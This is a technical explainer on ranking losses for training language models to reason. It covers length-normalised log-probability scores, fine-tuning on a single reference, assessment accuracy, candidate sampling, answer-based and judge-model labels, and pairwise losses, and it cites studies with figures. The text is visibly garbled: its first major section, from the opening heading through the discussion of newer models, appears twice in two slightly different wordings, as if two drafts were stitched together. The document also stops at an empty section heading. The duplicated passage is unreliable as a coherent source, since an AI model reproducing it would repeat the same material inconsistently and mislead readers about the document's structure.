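# Ranking losses for training language models to reason: pairwise and listwise objectives with detached scores

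## How a language model scores its own reasoning

A ranking loss is a training objective that falls as better outputs come to score higher than worse ones. In training for reasoning, the outputs are several solutions that a language model has written to the same question, and each solution's score measures the probability the model assigns to its text. Training adjusts the model so that solutions that reach the right answer score higher than those that don't. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, tried this on four of Meta's Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of 2026. Before adding any ranking loss, they found that a fine-tuned model already gave the better solution the higher score about 70% of the time on school mathematics.

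### From token probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, then randomly draws one according to those probabilities. The reasoning text it writes before its final answer is called a chain of thought, or chain. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different chains and different answers.

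The model can also compute these probabilities for a chain that already exists. Their product is the probability of the whole chain. In practice, everyone uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A token that the model was certain of has a log-probability of zero, and every other token has a negative log-probability. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) give values for real reasoning text in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*. In the step "But again, only some cases are covered", the first token has a log-probability of −6.69, which is a probability of roughly 0.1%, and a token near the end has −0.11, or about 90%. The average log-probability over the step is −2.15.

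That average, taken over a whole chain, is the score:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{j=1}^{|c|} \log P(c_j \mid c_{<j}, q)$$

Here *q* is the question, *c* the chain, |*c*| its number of tokens, *c_j* its *j*-th token and *c_{<j}* the tokens before that one. The score *s* can't exceed zero because no term in the sum can. A score of −0.4 corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of e^−0.4, about 67%. Many papers use perplexity, e^−s, which falls as the score rises.

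Dividing the summed log-probabilities by length reduces the penalty on longer responses. Each term is zero or less, so an extra token can lower the sum but never raise it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a loss on raw sums can therefore favour shorter responses. If every token in two chains scores −0.4, the chains are equally fluent, but the sum is −20 for a chain of 50 tokens and −40 for one of 100. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a language model, uses a per-token mean in its preference loss because part of the gap between two sums would reflect the responses' lengths. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often four chat models scored the answer that human raters preferred higher than the one they rejected. The rate was 53 or 54% with division by length and 40 to 42%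 without it. Preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their sums.

After division by length, the score no longer measures how likely the model is to write the chain. A 100-token chain scoring −0.4 ranks above a 50-token chain scoring −0.5, but its summed log-probability is −40 against −25, so the model is about three million times less likely to produce it. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no clear way to sample from length-normalised likelihoods.

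The average is also biased by length, in favor of responses with longer reasoning steps. Wang, Miao and colleagues collected 20 responses to each of 800 mathematics problems and kept those with the highest average log-probability under a small Qwen model. These responses had systematically longer steps, while total response length had a much weaker effect. The first token of a step is usually improbable, because the reasoning can branch there, and it lowers the average less when the step is long. For example, a 67-token step that opens with "But again" averages −0.41, while an eight-token step with the same opening averages −2.15. A chain can therefore raise its score just by dividing its reasoning into fewer, longer steps.

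### Training on one reference solution

The usual way to teach a model to reason from examples is supervised fine-tuning: training it to reproduce given reference solutions token by token. Like all such training it needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and a gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter would have to move to increase that number. Training takes many small steps the opposite way. For a reference solution *r*, consisting of a chain and its answer, the loss is

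$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{|r|} \log P(r_j \mid r_{<j}, q)$$

The supervised fine-tuning loss is the negative average log-probability of the reference solution, multiplied by the solution's length. Supervised fine-tuning therefore raises the score of one solution per question.

Raising the reference token's probability lowers the total probability of the other tokens, since the probabilities at each position sum to one. The model computes a raw number for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is *p* − 1 for the reference token and *p* for every other token, where *p* is that token's probability. Each training step therefore pushes down every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, whether or not the token would have led to a right answer.

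In a word problem from Wang, Li and colleagues, Kate has 3 boxes of 64 crayons, melts 8 pieces into each crayon muffin and sells the muffins at $1.50 each. The reference solution finds 192 crayons, 24 muffins and $36, and its first word is "She". One model-written solution does the same arithmetic correctly but starts with "Kate". Another starts with "She" but adds 8 to 192 and gets 200 muffins and $300. Training on the reference makes "She" more probable as the first word and "Kate" less probable, so at that word the loss favors the wrong solution over the correct one. One word has little effect, but the same thing happens wherever a valid solution differs from the reference in wording, order of steps or method.

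Fine-tuned models still get better at problems they haven't seen, because all questions share the same parameters and practice on one solution carries over to others. But their solutions become less varied. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on rephrased mathematics problems and sampled 100 chains per test question. The chance that a single attempt was correct kept rising through training, while the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct peaked early and then fell. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model eventually placed most of its probability on a single chain per question. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) confirms the loss of diversity for the standard objective, and *SED-SFT* (2026) traces it to the same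 push towards the target token.

Still, a model could write with little variety and nevertheless rank other people's solutions sensibly. Whether it does is a separate measurement.

### Assessment accuracy and the pilot experiment

A chain counts as correct if its final answer matches the known answer, regardless of its steps, and as wrong otherwise. Assessment accuracy is measured on pairs of one correct and one wrong chain for the same question. It is the share of pairs in which the correct chain has the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

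The calculations from here on use an invented example in which a model has written four chains for one question. The correct chains, p1 and p2, score −0.4 and −0.9, and the wrong ones, n1 and n2, score −0.5 and −0.8. The margin of a pair is the correct chain's score minus the wrong chain's.

| Pair | Margin | Right order? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p1 and n1 | +0.1 | yes |
| p1 and n2 | +0.4 | yes |
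| p2 and n1 | −0.4 | no |
| p2 and n2 | −0.1 | no |

Two of the four pairs are in the right order, so assessment accuracy is 50%. The correct and wrong chains have the same average score, −0.65. The model scores p1 highest, but overall its scores predict correctness no better than chance.

In their pilot experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each of the four Llama models on GSM8K and on ECQA, a set of five-option commonsense questions with written explanations. They then had each fine-tuned model generate three correct and three wrong chains for every training question, giving nine pairs per question, and computed the scores. They read 50 examples and judged the correct chains noticeably better. The table gives assessment accuracy beside task accuracy, the share of test questions the model answers correctly when generating.

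| Model | GSM8K task | GSM8K assessment | ECQA task | ECQA assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 7B | 36.5% | 68.4% | 70.4% | 61.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.7% | 71.2% | 72.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 13B | 42.1% | 72.3% | 72.7% | 61.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 47.3% | 73.1% | 74.8% | 62.3% |

The models put more than a quarter of the GSM8K pairs and nearly two fifths of the ECQA pairs in the wrong order, even though they had just trained on these questions with a worked solution to each. Wang and colleagues call this assessment misalignment and attribute it to fine-tuning with a single reference. The pilot doesn't establish that cause, since it has no comparison with models fine-tuned on several solutions per question, or with the same models before fine-tuning.

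Part of the trouble may lie in the score itself. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) reports that when later steps follow correctly from a wrong intermediate result, negative perplexity, which orders chains exactly as the score does, rates those steps about as highly as the steps of a sound chain. The $300 crayon solution has this pattern, with a correct multiplication following a wrong addition. Averaging makes the bad step even harder to detect. If one token's log-probability in a 100-token chain drops from −0.1 to −3, the score falls by only 0.029.

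Comparable figures for newer models are mostly worse, though none measures quite the same thing. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. It reports within-question AUROC, the probability that a random correct response outscores a random wrong response to the same question, which is assessment accuracy with half credit for ties. Average top-token log-probability reached 0.528, barely above chance, with individual models between 0.471 and 0.667. This measure uses the most probable token at each position, whether or not the model wrote it, and the questions are much harder than GSM8K, so I would not read the drop from 70% as a decline over time.

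## How a language model scores its own reasoning

A ranking loss is a training objective that falls as better outputs come to score higher than worse ones. In training for reasoning, the outputs are several solutions that one language model has written to the same question, and each solution's score measures how probable its text is under that same model. Training adjusts the model until solutions that reach the right answer score higher than those that don't. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, tried this on four of Meta's Llama models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards. Before adding any ranking loss, they measured how often a fine-tuned model already gave the better solution the higher score. On school mathematics, it did so about seven times in ten.

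### From token probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, and then draws one. A chain of thought, or chain, is the reasoning text the model writes before its final answer. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different chains and different answers.

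The model can also compute these probabilities for a chain that already exists. Their product is the probability of the whole chain. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of zero, and any less likely token has a negative one. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the values for some real reasoning text. In the step "But again, only some cases are covered", the first token has a log-probability of −6.69, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.1%. A token near the end has a log-probability of −0.11, which corresponds to a probability of about 90%. The average log-probability over the step is −2.15.

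That average, taken over a whole chain, is the score:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{j=1}^{|c|} \log P(c_j \mid c_{<j}, q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ the chain, $|c|$ its number of tokens, $c_j$ its $j$-th token and $c_{<j}$ the tokens before that one. Every term in the sum is at most zero, so the score is too. A score of −0.4 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) token probability of $e^{-0.4}$, about 67%. Many papers use perplexity, $e^{-s}$, an equivalent measure that falls as the score rises.

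Each token's log-probability is zero or less, so an extra token can never raise the sum and nearly always lowers it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a loss on raw sums can therefore favour shorter responses. Two chains whose tokens all score −0.4 are equally fluent, but the sum is −20 for 50 tokens and −40 for 100. Dividing by length gives both chains a score of −0.4. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a language model, uses a per-token mean in its preference loss because, with sums, part of the gap between two responses would reflect their lengths. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, counted how often four chat models assign a higher likelihood to the answer that human raters preferred than to the one they rejected. The models did so 53 or 54% of the time with division by length and 40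 to 42% without it. Preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their sums.

After dividing by length, the score no longer measures how likely the model is to write the chain. For example, a 100-token chain scoring −0.4 ranks above a 50-token chain scoring −0.5, but its summed log-probability is −40 rather than −25, so the model is about three million times less likely to produce it. Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised likelihoods.

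The average log-probability also has a length bias, because it favors longer reasoning steps. Wang, Miao and colleagues collected 20 responses to each of 800 mathematics problems and kept those with the highest average log-probability under a small Qwen model. The responses they kept had systematically longer steps. Total response length had a much weaker effect. The first token of a step is usually improbable, because that is where the reasoning can branch, and it lowers the average less in a long step. Of two steps that open with "But again", the 67-token one averages −0.41 and the eight-token one averages −2.15. A chain can therefore score higher just because its reasoning is divided into fewer, longer steps.

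### Training on one reference solution

The usual way to teach a model to reason from examples is supervised fine-tuning: training it to reproduce given reference solutions token by token. Like all such training it needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and a gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter would have to move to increase that number. Training takes many small steps the opposite way. For a reference solution $r$, consisting of a chain and its answer, the loss is

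$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{|r|} \log P(r_j \mid r_{<j}, q)$$

The supervised fine-tuning loss is the reference solution's average log-probability with the sign flipped, multiplied by the solution's length. Minimizing this loss therefore raises the score of one solution per question.

The probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising the reference token's probability lowers the total for the other tokens. The model gives each token a raw number, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is $p - 1$ if it is the reference token and $p$ otherwise. Each training step therefore pushes down the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability, whether or not that token would have led to a right answer.

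In a word problem from Wang and colleagues, Kate has 3 boxes of 64 crayons, melts 8 pieces into each crayon muffin and sells the muffins for $1.50 each. The reference solution starts with "She" and gets 192 crayons, 24 muffins and $36. One model-written solution does the same arithmetic but starts with "Kate". Another starts with "She" but adds 8 to 192, getting 200 muffins and $300. When a model trains on the reference, the loss at the first word lowers the probability of the correct alternative and raises that of the wrong one. The effect of one word is small, but the same thing happens wherever a valid solution differs from the reference in wording, order of steps or method.

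Fine-tuned models get better at problems outside their training data, because all questions share the same parameters and practice on one solution carries over to others. But their solutions become less varied. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on rephrased mathematics problems and sampled 100 chains per test question. The chance that a single attempt was correct kept rising through training, while the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct peaked early and then fell. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model eventually placed most of its probability on a single chain per question. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) confirms that the standard objective reduces diversity, and *SED-SFT* (2026) traces the loss to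 the same push towards the target token.

Still, a model could write with little variety and nevertheless rank a given set of solutions sensibly. Whether it does is a separate measurement.

### Assessment accuracy and the pilot experiment

A chain counts as correct if its final answer matches the known answer and wrong otherwise, regardless of its steps. Each correct chain is paired with each wrong chain for the same question. Assessment accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the correct chain has the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

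The arithmetic from here on uses an invented example in which a model has written four chains for one question. The correct chains, p1 and p2, score −0.4 and −0.9, and the wrong chains, n1 and n2, score −0.5 and −0.8. The margin of a pair is the correct chain's score minus the wrong chain's.

| Pair | Margin | Right order? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p1 and n1 | +0.1 | yes |
| p1 and n2 | +0.4 | yes |
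| p2 and n1 | −0.4 | no |
| p2 and n2 | −0.1 | no |

The top-scoring chain is correct, but only two of the four pairs are in the right order, so assessment accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. The correct and wrong chains have the same average score, −0.65.

In their pilot experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each of the four Llama models on GSM8K and on ECQA, a set of five-option commonsense questions with written explanations. Each fine-tuned model then generated three correct and three wrong chains for every training question, which makes nine pairs of one correct and one wrong chain, and the researchers computed the scores. They also read 50 examples and judged the correct chains noticeably better. The table gives assessment accuracy beside task accuracy, the share of test questions that the model answers correctly when it generates.

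| Model | GSM8K task | GSM8K assessment | ECQA task | ECQA assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 7B | 36.5% | 68.4% | 70.4% | 61.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.7% | 71.2% | 72.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 13B | 42.1% | 72.3% | 72.7% | 61.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 47.3% | 73.1% | 74.8% | 62.3% |

The models put more than a quarter of the GSM8K pairs and nearly two fifths of the ECQA pairs in the wrong order, even though they had just trained on the same questions with a worked solution to each. Wang and colleagues call this assessment misalignment and attribute it to fine-tuning with a single reference solution per question. The pilot doesn't establish that cause, because it includes no comparison with models fine-tuned on several solutions per question or with the same models before fine-tuning.

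The score itself may be part of the problem. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) reports that after an early mistake, later steps that follow correctly from the wrong intermediate result get about the same negative perplexity as the steps of a sound chain. Negative perplexity ranks chains in exactly the same order as the score. The $300 crayon solution fits this pattern, with a wrong addition followed by a correct multiplication. Averaging makes the wrong step even harder to detect. If one token's log-probability in a 100-token chain drops from −0.1 to −3, the score falls by only 0.029.

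Scores for newer models are mostly lower, though the measures are not quite the same. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. It reports within-question AUROC, the probability that a random correct response outscores a random wrong response to the same question. This is assessment accuracy with half credit for ties. Average top-token log-probability reached 0.528, barely above chance, with individual models between 0.471 and 0.667. This measure uses the most probable token at each position, whether or not the model wrote it, and the questions are much harder than GSM8K. The gap between this result and the pilot's 70% is therefore not evidence of a decline over time. Self-certainty, which averages over the 20 most probable tokens, reached 0.615.

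Zhou and colleagues found that the top-token measure ranked the correct response above the wrong one in about 70% of pairs when the two responses came from different questions, but in 51% when they came from the same question. Much of the measure's apparent ability to identify correct responses therefore reflects which questions are easy, and that doesn't help in choosing among responses to one question.

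Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 chains per GSM8K problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Mean confidence, computed from the 20 most probable tokens, had a within-problem AUROC of 0.595. Ranking the chains by length alone, shortest first, gave 0.636. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) found mean log-probability useless for detecting errors in all three models it tested, because the tuned threshold passed every chain as correct.

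Wang and colleagues concluded that the score was worth training because models with higher task accuracy also had higher assessment accuracy, with correlations of 0.93 on GSM8K and 0.98 on ECQA. Each correlation is based on only four models. Fisher's approximation, which is crude at this sample size, gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to almost 1 for the GSM8K correlation. On ECQA, the models' assessment accuracies span only 0.7 percentage points. The models also differ in size and pretraining, either of which could improve both answering and scoring without one causing the other.

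A model can get better at scoring its reasoning without getting better at answering. Chen and colleagues studied the same kind of measure, which they call ranking accuracy. Early in preference training, it rose along with the share of answers that judges prefer, but the relation reversed once the model had moved far from its starting point. Some of the models that Wang and colleagues later trained with ranking losses gained assessment accuracy while their task accuracy collapsed. Results from four correlated models per dataset are a reason to try training on the scores, but they can't show that better scoring causes better answers.

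Training on the scores means deciding which of them the loss may move. Detaching a score means using its value in the loss while treating it as a constant in the gradient computation. In the line below, the wrong chain's score still affects the size of the loss, but only the correct chain's score passes a gradient back to the model:

`loss = log(1 + exp(detach(s_wrong) - s_correct))`

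## Sampling candidate chains and labelling them

A ranking loss needs at least two chains for the same question and a reason to prefer one of them. Wang and colleagues used each fine-tuned Llama model to generate six chains for every training question, then labelled the chains by their final answers, as in the pilot. This takes no human work beyond the original answers, but a final answer is only indirect evidence of whether the steps before it are correct.

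### Drawing the candidates

The score measures how probable a text is under the model in training, so it matters which model wrote the text. If a stronger model wrote the correct chains and the model in training wrote the wrong ones, the two groups would differ in style as well as correctness, and training could lower the loss just by making the stronger model's phrasing more probable. Sampling all the chains from the model in training avoids this, and those chains contain the mistakes it makes. However, they become outdated as the model changes. Wang and colleagues sampled once, before training with the ranking loss, whereas reinforcement learning methods keep sampling new chains during training.

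Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, instead trained a separate reward model, which takes a chain and outputs a number for its quality. Such a model has to score chains written by other models, and they drew its training chains from seven models in the Qwen3, DeepSeek-Distill and GPT-OSS families, with four chains per model for each question.

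The temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is. The model divides each token's logit $z_v$ by $T$ before converting the logits into probabilities:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Wang and colleagues used a temperature of $T = 1$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used 0.7, which turns a 90–10 choice between two tokens into roughly 96–4. They also sampled only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. A low temperature suits a user who wants one good answer, but it is a drawback for a ranking loss because it produces fewer distinct chains.

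That supply is already limited because fine-tuned models generate duplicate chains. Duplicates distort training because each one forms its own pairs. In the four-chain example, p1 outscores both wrong chains and p2 outscores neither. A second copy of p1 adds two correctly ordered pairs, so assessment accuracy rises from 50% to 67% even though the model hasn't changed.

Wang and colleagues removed duplicate chains in an experiment on sample size, but they don't say what counted as a duplicate. Exact text matching keeps both chains when they differ only by a comma. Matching only the sequence of equations merges those two, but it also merges chains that explain the same equations differently.

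The researchers sampled 0, 8, 16, 32 or 64 chains per question from the fine-tuned Llama 7B, and task accuracy kept rising up to 64. They suggest that more chains give the model more material for learning to tell good reasoning from bad. But more samples also bring more distinct correct solutions, which could help without any ranking, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Questions that yield no pairs

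When all six chains for a question are correct, or all six are wrong, there is no pair to rank, so the ranking loss is zero. The question still contributes to training through supervised fine-tuning on its reference solution, which Wang and colleagues used alongside the ranking loss.

The chance that the $k$ chains sampled for a question are all correct or all incorrect depends on the question's difficulty. If each chain is independently correct with probability $p$, this chance is $p^k + (1-p)^k$.

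| Chance that one chain is correct | No pairs from 6 chains | From 16 chains | From 64 chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% or 80% | 26% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 74% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 94% | 85% | 53% |

Six chains are enough for questions that the model gets right about half the time. For very easy or very hard questions, the six are usually all correct or all wrong, which leaves nothing to rank. Larger samples may improve results partly because they produce pairs for some of these questions.

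Wang and colleagues give no rule for questions whose sampled chains are all correct or all wrong. Sampling can continue until both kinds appear, but the number of samples needed grows quickly as the model's accuracy on a question approaches 0% or 100%. If every sampled chain is wrong, the reference solution can serve as the correct candidate, though this brings back the difference in style between reference and sampled chains. If every chain is correct, forming a pair requires a finer label than whether the final answer is correct.

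Larger samples also make the number of pairs vary more between questions. With 64 chains, a question yields 1,024 pairs of correct and incorrect chains if half the chains are correct, but only 63 if one is. Zhang and colleagues took at most four pairs per question so that no question would dominate their data.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Matching answers takes little effort and works on average. Among the chains that Wang and colleagues read, those with correct answers were better than those with wrong ones. The main error of this method is rewarding chains that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

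The crayon problem allows this. Kate makes 3 × 64 ÷ 8 = 24 muffins and earns $36. A chain that multiplies 3 boxes by 8 pieces also gets 24 muffins and $36, but only because 64 ÷ 8 happens to be 8. The multiplication makes no sense and ignores the 64 crayons in each box. One of the models that Wang and colleagues trained wrote 3 × 8 = 24 on this problem, before its output broke down into repeated fractions.

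Suppose this shortcut is p2 from the running example, with a score of −0.9, and n1 is a chain with a score of −0.5 that correctly finds 192 crayons and 24 muffins but gets the last multiplication wrong and answers $34. The model gives the better reasoning the higher score, but under the answer labels this ranking counts as an error. For this pair, the loss at the end of the previous section is log(1 + e^0.4) = 0.91. That loss treats the wrong chain's score as a constant, so training can reduce it only by raising the shortcut's score. Raising that score to −0.4 reduces the loss to 0.64.

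The mislabelled pair gets a larger gradient than a correctly labelled one. The gradient on p2's score has magnitude 0.60, against 0.48 for p1 paired with the same wrong chain, because the loss gives larger gradients where the model's order disagrees with the labels. If the next problem has boxes of 96 crayons, the right answer is 36 muffins, but the shortcut still gives 24. Assessment accuracy won't reveal the damage because it is based on the same labels, so the new order counts as an improvement.

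In a preliminary analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that some chains used illogical shortcuts or spurious mathematics but still reached the right answer. They don't report how common these chains were.

The share of correct multiple-choice answers that are lucky guesses can be roughly estimated by assuming that a model either solves a question properly or guesses evenly among five options. It then guesses right once for every four wrong answers, so the rate of lucky guesses is a quarter of the error rate. The fine-tuned Llama 7B answered 70.4% of ECQA questions correctly, so about 10% of its correct answers would be lucky. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five options each, it answered only 31.2% correctly, and the share would be 55%. Real errors don't spread evenly over the options, and these accuracies are for test questions, while the candidates come from training questions.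 Still, answer labels are much less reliable on AQUA-RAT than on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number and lucky guesses should be much rarer.

### Ratings from a judge model

A judge model that reads the steps can, in principle, detect the shortcut. Wang and colleagues built a small dataset, GSM8K-RANK, this way. They generated eight chains for each of 1,000 questions picked at random from the GSM8K training set, then had ChatGPT rate every chain, given the question and the reference solution. They instructed it to act as a grade-school mathematics teacher, compare the chain with the reference step by step, deduct one point out of ten for each wrong step, and write down its evidence before giving a rating. They took three ratings per chain and ordered the chains by the average.

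Eight chains with eight different ratings give 28 pairs, even if their answers are all right or all wrong. But the rubric has odd consequences. The table shows the ratings it gives three crayon chains, worked out by hand, alongside the two other kinds of label.

| Steps of the chain | Answer match | Rating under the rubric | Verdict on steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 64 = 192; 192 ÷ 8 = 24; 24 × 1.50 = 36 | correct | 10 | all right |
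| 3 × 8 = 24; 24 × 1.50 = 36 | correct | 9 | first step wrong |
| 3 × 64 = 192; 192 + 8 = 200; 200 × 1.50 = 300 | wrong | 9 | second step wrong |

The shortcut scores below the sound chain, as it should. But it ties with the chain in which Kate earns $300, because each has one wrong step, so the two can't form a pair. The prompt also included an instruction to consider whether the answer was correct, but didn't specify how many points that was worth. It set a scale of 1 to 10 and then required "ONLY a single digit", which rules out a 10. Comparing each chain step by step with one reference solution also risks marking down a valid solution that uses a different approach, which is the problem the extra chains were supposed to fix.

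Wang and colleagues checked 20 random examples by hand and found that ChatGPT's scores aligned well with human assessment, but they give no agreement rate. Even if all 20 had agreed, the error rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The check is therefore weak evidence that the scores are reliable across all 8,000 rated chains. Training on these chains later raised task accuracy with some ranking losses and ruined it with others.

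### Step verdicts and comparisons of whole traces

A process reward model scores each step of a chain. It locates the error, so training could in principle leave the good steps alone. But ranking whole chains requires a rule for combining the step scores. Averaging them hides a single fatal mistake, just as it does with token probabilities. Using the lowest step score avoids this, but then a single misjudged step decides the chain's rank.

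Zhang and colleagues had a judge compare two reasoning traces at a time instead of giving each an absolute score. A trace is the reasoning text without the final response. They started from 64,000 mathematics and science questions and kept only traces with verified correct answers. In their preliminary analysis, pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer had given the judge an ambiguous choice between mostly sound reasoning with one small error and bad reasoning that reached the right answer. The filter removes that conflict and leaves correctness to an answer checker.

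Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge and had it compare shortened versions of the traces instead of the raw texts. The procedure first cuts each trace into steps at blank lines and at typical opening words such as "so" and "but". The judge then decides which earlier steps each new step builds on, which turns the trace into a graph with branches and mergers. Two shorter versions are made from this graph: an outline with a one-sentence summary of each block, and the full text of the path that leads to the answer. The judge compares the outlines for efficiency and for coherence, does the same for the main paths, and combines the four verdicts into one preference. Because judges can favor whichever text comes first, Zhang and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and kept only consistent verdicts without ties. Roughly 130,000 comparisons produced 103,000 training pairs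 and about 1,500 validation pairs, at about five cents per training pair.

They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs and called it the Thinking Reward Model. It agreed with the preference label on 1,326 of 1,497 held-out pairs, or 88.6%. On the same pairs, two process reward models scored much lower, with ReasonFlux-PRM at 62.5% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM at 46.3%, slightly below chance. Both traces in every pair end in the right answer, and half of the judge's criteria concern efficiency, so a good step checker may find nothing wrong with either trace. The low scores therefore aren't evidence that these two models misjudge steps.

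The 88.6% has a similar limitation. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced both the training and validation labels, so the figure measures how well the reward model imitates its judge. The filter had also removed pairs that the judge had labelled inconsistently, which are presumably the hardest. A separate check, in which three human experts labelled 400 pairs, is more informative. The experts agreed with the dataset on 90.0% of the pairs they didn't call a tie, and three other language models agreed on between 86.3% and 93.0%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many ties they left out. If the reward model's errors and the judge's were independent, the reward model would match the experts on about 81% of untied pairs.

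Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition provides a test that doesn't depend on the judge's preferences. Qwen3-8B answered 44.7% of problems correctly with a single attempt, and 64.0% when the reward model chose among 16 attempts. The reward model was trained only on correct traces, so what it learned about good reasoning also helped it identify right answers. This result covers only selection among finished chains, and doesn't show whether the reward model would stay reliable if a language model were trained against it.

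### Whole chains or continuations from a shared beginning

All these labels except the step verdicts apply to a whole chain. The $300 crayon chain starts with a correct step, 3 × 64 = 192, but a loss that lowers the chain's score also lowers the probability of that step.

Length normalisation can make this worse. Suppose a correct chain of 100 tokens and a wrong chain of 50 share the same opening. Each opening token has weight 1/100 in the correct chain's score and 1/50 in the wrong chain's, so its net weight in the margin is −0.01. A loss that widens the margin through both scores pushes down the log-probability of every shared token, with the same size of weight as it pushes up each later token of the correct chain. Treating the shared opening as part of the prompt and scoring only what follows removes the effect.

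In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs to train reasoning models not to abandon a promising idea too early. They split each response into "thoughts" wherever a step opened with a phrase such as "alternatively", or where the model's next-token probabilities were unusually spread out on both sides of a step boundary. They then gave the model the question and one thought, and had it continue to an answer while they suppressed words that usually signal a change of direction. If the answer was right, the forced continuation became the preferred text and the rest of the original response became the rejected text.

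Most thoughts fail this test and are discarded. For Qwen3-8B, 1,051 responses contained 15,185 thoughts and produced 1,757 pairs, or about 60,000 generated tokens per pair. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged about 8% of a sample of the discarded thoughts potentially viable. Discarding a good thought wastes data but doesn't add a false label. A forced continuation that reaches the right answer by luck does add one, because only the final answer is checked.

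The model also wrote the rejected continuation with all its earlier thoughts in context, but the loss scores it after a shared beginning that contains only the question and a single thought. References to the missing thoughts could lower the continuation's score for reasons unrelated to its quality. Nobody checks whether the rejected continuation is wrong, and it may well reach the right answer later.

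Peng and colleagues compared the two units under the same pairwise loss on length-normalised scores.

| Model and pairs | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | 82.0% | 4,385 | 27.5% | 11,273 |
| with whole-chain pairs | 81.6% | 4,049 | 29.2% | 10,592 |
| with thought-level pairs | 83.6% | 2,691 | 30.8% | 7,577 |
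| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 91.4% | 4,724 | 62.1% | 10,895 |
| with whole-chain pairs | 93.6% | 2,908 | 60.8% | 9,151 |
| with thought-level pairs | 93.4% | 2,139 | 64.6% | 7,640 |

Thought-level pairs made responses clearly shorter, but the accuracy differences are small. AIME has 30 problems and Peng and colleagues ran it eight times, so the 3.8-point gap for Qwen3-8B is nine answers out of 240. The benefit also depends on the loss. With a loss on summed log-probabilities, thought-level pairs left response lengths almost unchanged and gave lower AIME accuracy than whole-chain pairs on both models.

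The suppressed words include "check", "verify" and "wait", so the preferred continuations contain little explicit checking. A model trained on them could learn to continue with a wrong idea. Peng and colleagues tested this by giving models a wrong first thought to continue from. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered and answered correctly in 20.3% of cases, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B did so in 26.6%, up from 23.5%.

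## Binary and pairwise losses

Once the chains have labels, the loss determines how strongly training raises or lowers each chain's score. RRHF, the logistic loss and the pooled loss of Wang and colleagues all compare average log-probabilities directly. DPO and KTO measure how far the model has moved from a reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. Training raises a score when its gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive.

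### Losses on the average log-probability

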